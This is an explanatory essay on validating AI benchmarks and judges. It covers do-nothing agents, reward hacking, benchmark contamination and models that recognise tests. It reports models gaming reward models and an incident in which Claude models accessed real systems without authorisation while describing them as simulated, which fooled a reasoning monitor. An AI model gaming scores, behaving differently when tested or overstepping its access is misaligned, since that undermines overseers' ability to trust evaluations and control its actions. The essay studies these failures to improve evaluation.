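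Some models also gave conflicting answers when the format of the question changed. When asked for the highest tax worth paying, Haiku gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 for a household earning $100,000, yet it had voted for a $3,000 tax on a household earning less. These answers conflict whatever the true value of clean water is. The researchers did not test whether swapping the order of "yes" and "no" changed the votes, so Haiku's votes may reflect a tendency to agree rather than a high valuation of clean water. In either case, they were useless as advice about how high a tax is worth paying.

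### Coherent answers can be wrong

Alexander and Kling stress that passing the tests shows a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct. A model might pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance.

Suppose one adviser recommends voting yes whenever the tax is below 0.2% of income, and another whenever it is below 2%. For a household earning $75,000, the limits are $150 and $1,500. Both advisers halve their limit for a distant watershed. They pass the price, distance and income tests. They also pass the other scope tests, which require only that a larger policy is worth no less than a smaller one, although neither adviser considers how much cleaner the water would get. At a tax of $500, they give opposite advice, so at least one must be wrong.

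The newest models' answers may have a similar problem. Sonnet 5's estimates at that income averaged about four times those of the people surveyed, and Terra's about six times. Their estimates also rose faster with income than people's usually do. People's answers to such surveys are uncertain too, so the models weren't necessarily wrong, but the gap is a reason not to assume that coherent answers are accurate.

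A support company could devise similar tests for an agent that offers compensation for late deliveries. The offer should be at least as large for a ten-day delay as for a two-day delay, and it should not depend on the customer's name. An agent that broke either rule would need fixing, but following both would not show that its offers were adequate, because an agent that offered everyone a dollar would also pass.

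### Scoring an agent that does nothing

Evaluators can also check a benchmark by scoring an agent that makes no attempt at the tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did this with τ-bench, which tests agents on customer requests to an airline and a retailer. The designers had deliberately made 38% of the airline tasks impossible, for example by having a customer ask to change a non-changeable ticket. An agent passed these tasks if it left the booking records as they were, so an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

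Leaving the records alone was the right outcome, but the empty agent did so without knowing the airline's rules. Reporting scores separately for possible and impossible tasks would reveal this, since the agent would score about 0% on the possible tasks and 100% on the impossible ones.

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, turn the check into a rule. A metric *f* is fit to be a headline result only if the agent that does nothing scores clearly below a reference agent:

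*f*(does nothing) + *ε* ≤ *f*(reference agent), with *ε* > 0

They adopted the rule after testing an agent that translates database programs from Oracle to PostgreSQL. An empty translation had beaten the real agent on every headline metric they published. One metric compared the output of each translated program with the original's and counted two blank outputs as a perfect match. Since 11 of the first 20 original programs printed nothing, an empty translation would score at least 55% on those 20.

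A benchmark can satisfy the rule even when its scorer is badly flawed. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from a faulty data service. An empty submission with tidy paperwork scored 0.648 and a correct one scored 0.987, so the benchmark would have satisfied the rule. But a submission of invented records also scored 0.987, because the scorer checked the format and the agent's own report without comparing the records with the true ones.

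The benchmark's second fault was that its supporting software made most of the important decisions, such as when to retry a failed request. As a result, two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When Zhang and colleagues had the models make those decisions and scored the records against the true ones, the results for eight models ranged from 0.000 to 0.974.

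Benchmark designers have begun to report how an agent that does nothing scores on their own tests. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, reports that such an agent succeeds on none of the benchmark's 397 tasks. This rules out credit for inaction, but an agent could still get credit for invented results.

The support company could apply the check to its seven-day outcome as well as to its judge. If the company counts a problem as solved whenever the customer makes no further contact, an agent that never answers will appear to solve some problems, because some customers who get no reply will give up.

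### Repeating a comparison on text the score did not use

Developers often validate a score by comparing it with an easily obtained label, such as whether a reply contains refusal words. If the score and the label come from the same few words, they may agree because of those words even if neither reflects the quality of interest. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) proposes keeping the score unchanged and taking the label only from text that was not used to compute the score.

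One proxy score was based on how different the first 50 characters of two models' replies were. A high score was supposed to indicate that one model had refused a request and the other had not. When asked how to steal a car, one model began by describing its thinking process, and the other began by saying that it could not give instructions. The score and a keyword rule both indicated a disagreement, but the first model went on to refuse too.

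The table shows the score's AUC (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) for that experiment and for one on factual questions. In the factual-question experiment, the easily obtained label depended on whether the expected answer appeared in the text.

| What the score had to predict | Refusals (450 prompts) | Correct answers (2,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap label from the first 50 characters | 0.985 | 0.697 |
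| Cheap label from the later text only | 0.693 | 0.634 |
| Judgement of the complete replies | 0.592 | 0.513 |

For refusals, most of the agreement disappeared when the label came from later text, which suggests that the agreement was due to the models' stock openings. An experiment on another set of 1,319 prompts supports this explanation. Removing the stock openings lowered the score's AUC for the keyword label from 0.866 to 0.596, while deleting the same amount of text at random lowered it by 0.042. The 0.592 in the table is less certain, because people who checked a sample found that the judge had reported far too many disagreements.

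The factual questions show the limit of the method, which Weon and Kang state in general terms: "Absence of a flag is not endorsement." A good part of the agreement survived on the later text, which might have reassured a developer, yet the score predicted correctness no better than guessing. The researchers knew this only because they had judgements of the complete answers.

Outsiders can rarely run the check, because it requires the original replies. Weon and Kang looked for these in 38 papers on systems that choose between models or decide when to defer to another model, and found that none had released them. A company that keeps its own conversations has the replies it needs. If its judge gives high marks to replies that promise a refund, the company could validate the judge by looking for the payment in its accounts, but it should not do so by searching the same replies for the word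 "refund".

### How much a pass is worth

Failing a validity check disqualifies a proxy only if every good measure would pass that check. An adviser that votes yes at any price clearly fails such a check. Two bias benchmarks that rank models differently may both be valid, since they could be measuring different kinds of bias.

The value of passing a validity check depends on how many bad proxies the check would catch. Suppose that 50 of 100 proxies track their targets, and that a check rejects 20 of the other 50 and none of the good ones. Of the 80 that pass, 50 are good, so passing raises the chance that a proxy is good from 50% to about 63%. A second check that rejects the same 20 proxies would add nothing, but one that rejects 20 of the remaining 30 bad proxies would raise the chance to about 83%.

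Nobody knows these rates for real benchmarks, but the example supports combining checks that detect different faults, such as scoring both an empty submission and an invented one. A pass is weaker evidence if developers have tuned a system to the check, or if a model can recognise a test and behave differently.

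## AI systems that are optimised for a test or recognise it

AI developers choose between versions of a system by their test scores and train systems to raise those scores, and the systems can sometimes recognise the tests. A heart does not change to produce a better wedge pressure. This difference is a serious objection to borrowing cardiologists' methods, because the conditions under which a score is valid may change from one version of a system to the next.

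The objection covers three different problems. A company that releases the highest-scoring of many versions of its agent will tend to pick one whose score was inflated by luck. If the company trains the agent to raise its score, the agent may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring. And an agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it than with customers.

### Choosing the highest score

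Suppose a company builds 20 versions of its support agent. On average they solve 60% of customers' problems, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between versions. The test has a random error, also with a standard deviation of 2 points. If both follow bell curves, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 65.3%, but the version that gets it will solve only about 62.6% of problems. The rule is:

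true gain = apparent gain × *V*true / (*V*true + *V*error)

Here *V*true is the variance of true performance and *V*error is the variance of the test's errors. Both are 4 in this example, so half of the apparent gain is due to luck.

| Versions tested | Standard deviation of the test's error | Highest score | True performance of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 points | 65.3% | 62.6% |
| 200 | 2 points | 67.8% | 63.9% |
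| 20 | 1 point (four times as many tickets) | 64.2% | 63.3% |

Cardiologists face the same problem. If they enrol patients in a study because of a high wedge pressure, the patients' next readings tend to be lower even without treatment. A repeat measurement corrects for this in both fields. If the company scores the chosen version on new tickets, it should get about 62.6%.

In this example, testing more versions always helps a little, because the errors are unrelated to quality. Errors that favour rare, bad outputs are more dangerous. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which a proxy overrates poor outputs that are rare at first. Shifting towards high-scoring outputs raised the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, but shifting further lowered it to 0.40.

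Developers often get their scores from a reward model, which learns from comparisons between pairs of replies to predict which ones people prefer. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising a system against such a model first improves its true quality, which then stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the improvement in a simplified setting:

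gain ≤ *σ*√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of true quality across replies, *K* measures how far the system's replies have moved from its original ones, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. If *K* is large and *pM* is 500, the limit is about 3.7 standard deviations. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 5.3.

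In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The gains closely followed the formula's shape (an R² of 97 to 99%), both when they picked the best of several replies and when they made high-scoring replies more likely. They conclude that this kind of optimisation resembles choosing among random draws on noisy evidence, much like the company choosing among its 20 versions.

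Training a reward model on more data makes it more reliable for choosing among replies. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used reward models trained on different amounts of data to pick the highest-scoring of 64 replies, and used two larger reward models as the standard of true quality. The share of the gain in score that had no matching gain in true quality fell from 42% with 5,000 training comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

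### Training on the score

Unlike selection, training can produce replies that a system does not already give. Wang and colleagues trained small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against two about equally accurate reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. By the end of training, 41 to 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in true quality. True quality stopped improving but did not collapse, which the researchers attribute to a penalty that kept the models close to their original behaviour.

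The models learned different behaviour depending on the flaws in their reward model. Neither reward model could check facts, but the Qwen-based one gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama-based one gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look up an answer. The researchers tested the trained models with 300 factual questions and about 300 questions on studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the Qwen model, then for the Llama model.

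| | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a reward model | 10%, 21% | 83%, 95% |
| Trained on the Qwen-based reward model | 10%, 10% | 97%, 100% |
| Trained on the Llama-based reward model | 67%, 98% | 17%, 30% |

The two reward models would have scored equally on an accuracy check before training. Henry (2026) argues in *Beyond Static Snapshots* that developers usually check a reward model before training starts, but not as training changes the replies it has to score.

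The study also found that when a Qwen model was trained on the Qwen-based reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the gain that true quality did not match. When the researchers skipped this training and only picked the best of many replies from the model, formatting accounted for none of the unmatched gain.

Training can also make a system worse. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring the answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of health questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from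 its peak.

A constant bias would shift all of a judge's scores equally, so it cannot explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet might have become harsher as the style of the answers changed. They think this is less likely because the model's increasingly uniform answers, and the criteria that GPT-4o mini wrongly counted as met, suggested that the model had learned to fill in templates.

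Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step made such shortcuts less reliable and raised Sonnet's scores late in training by 2 points for medicine and 7 for science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger loss in a model trained for legal reasoning. Its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. 141 answers went from right to wrong, and 4 went from wrong to right.

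Checking some replies during training can help. Wang and colleagues scored a random share of replies by the standard of true quality and added a penalty for those that the reward model had greatly overrated. Without these checks, AI judges preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 66.6% of the time. Checking 20% of replies raised this to 71.4%, but checking 2% with penalties ten times as large barely helped (67.2%). Checking only suspicious replies raised it to 73.1%, though there were weak signs that the model learned to stay just below the threshold for a check. Two common remedies, penalising long replies and using the lower of two reward models' scores, gave worse results than no checks.

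### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A system can also do well on a test because it saw the answers in training. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model edits the code, and automated tests check whether it has fixed the problem. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which make up about 16% of the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the problem description. If none of the faulty problems could be solved fairly, no model could legitimately score above about 84%,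 and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The audit covered only hard problems, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. Epoch AI is a research group that runs the test independently. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of the error rate, 5 to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems before. It had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to make GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recall them. Each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, it reasoned from its knowledge of the software's release notes to guess a detail missing from the description. This could have happened without developers intending it, since many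 of them train on public code.

Epoch AI blocks internet access during the test and deletes each project's later history, so a model can't look up the human solution. These precautions don't affect what the model learned before the test. Cardiologists don't have this problem, because publishing one patient's wedge pressure doesn't make the next patient's reading less accurate.

The tests could also be too lenient. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review solutions that had passed, and reported that the maintainers would not have merged many of them into the main code. Memorisation or lenient tests could therefore raise a score, and tests that rejected good work could lower it.

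### Tests that a model recognises

There is good evidence that models can often tell tests from ordinary use, but it is less clear how much this changes their behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models as they read prompts. In every model, activity in at least one layer separated benchmark prompts from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. Yet a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs, and the two measures were almost unrelated across prompts. Benchmark prompts also differ from users' messages in subject and style, so separating them does not prove that a model represents the idea of being tested.

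Counting how often a model mentions being tested can mislead evaluators about how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

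Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect silent recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained the model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. None of three families of detection method predicted the symbol reliably, and the best method in each family had a median AUC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts. The symbol is also an imperfect label for recognition, since the model added it to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU but only 5% on a benchmark of harmful requests.

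Models that suspect a test may behave more safely or less safely. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes were unsafe when the model's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task might both look like a test and prompt more caution. In another episode, a model suspected a test, reasoned that the evaluators probably wanted it to follow a hazardous instruction, and followed it.

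Altering a model's internal activity gives better evidence of cause. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing activity linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that test awareness can make models more willing to comply with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a test makes a model look safer than it is.

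The context of a test can affect an LLM judge too. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three judges label the same 1,520 replies as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about the consequences of their verdicts. In the largest shift, one judge flagged 33.1% of borderline replies as unsafe without the sentence and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the model being widely deployed. Its reasoning never mentioned the consequences. Most of the other shifts were smaller but also towards leniency. A company can easily avoid this by leaving such information out of the judge's instructions.

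Exploiting a score and recognising a test are not always separate. OpenAI describes a model that reasoned about its reward and its grade almost interchangeably and referred to both an evaluation and a training environment.

### Real systems described as simulations

Evaluators usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a different failure, in four incidents where Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to it.

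In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence the model had received to separate copies of it, without the surrounding context. The copies rated 79% of the evidence as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions.

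Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. When a message said explicitly that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original course, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

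A model's statement that it is in a test is therefore weak evidence of why it acts that way. Such a statement can also mislead other checks. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident because the monitor accepted the argument that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem. None had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but it does not show how often these models would do the same to real systems.

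### Treating to a number in medicine

Doctors also optimise for measures when they treat patients to reach a target number, as they often do, for example with haematocrit in the Epogen trial and cardiac output in intensive care. If a hospital paid doctors to keep wedge pressure below 15 mmHg, they could meet the target with drugs that hardly change the ventricle's volume, or by placing the transducer too high.

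In this comparison, the developer is like the doctor and training is like the treatment. Cardiologists therefore have experience with measures that people try to improve. They habitually ask whether a treatment changed the target or only the reading, which is a useful habit for AI evaluators too.

But doctors optimise for wedge pressure much less intensively than AI training optimises for a score. A doctor tries a few treatments and can see whether the patient gets worse, while each of Wang and colleagues' training runs scored about 307,000 replies automatically. Adopting a target also doesn't change the heart's physiology, so a stiff ventricle remains a reason to distrust a high wedge pressure, whereas training an AI system can create faults that nobody had anticipated.

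In the nearest medical parallel to test recognition, some patients' blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it. Doctors get round this by having them wear a monitor at home.

### Which checks still work

A check that corrects for luck may be useless against a flaw in the scoring. The table applies four checks to the support agent.

| Check | A version scored highest by luck | Training exploited a scoring flaw | The agent recognises the test |
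|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, fresh tickets | Works | Fails, because the flaw remains | Fails |
| People regrade the same replies | Works in part, because the tickets may have suited that version | Works if people do not share the flaw | Fails, because live replies may differ |
| More realistic tests | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |
| Outcomes for random live customers | Works | Works | Works if the agent cannot tell which cases count |

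Several teams are trying to make tests more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) generate several candidates for each step of a simulation and keep the most realistic one. They also run coding models inside software that resembles what real users have. Together, the two techniques made tests harder to distinguish from real use than either did alone.

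*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own coding work to find out what makes a model suspect it is being tested. If the task itself raises the suspicion, it should do so in real use too, so the result may still be informative. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment is a fault in the test.

Evaluators can also try to suppress test awareness directly. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026), researchers trained a model to write code differently in tests, then altered its internal activity until it wrote as it would in deployment. The technique was less dependable in Donnelly and colleagues' model. It reduced the share of answers containing the symbol for a recognised test from 14.8% to 0.9% on real users' messages, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU.

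Random audits of live cases are the hardest check to evade, but they are poor at finding rare failures. If an agent does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. Anthropic's initial search missed one of its four incidents, and the company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An audit also finds harm only after it has happened. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents. That safeguard does not depend on measuring the model correctly.
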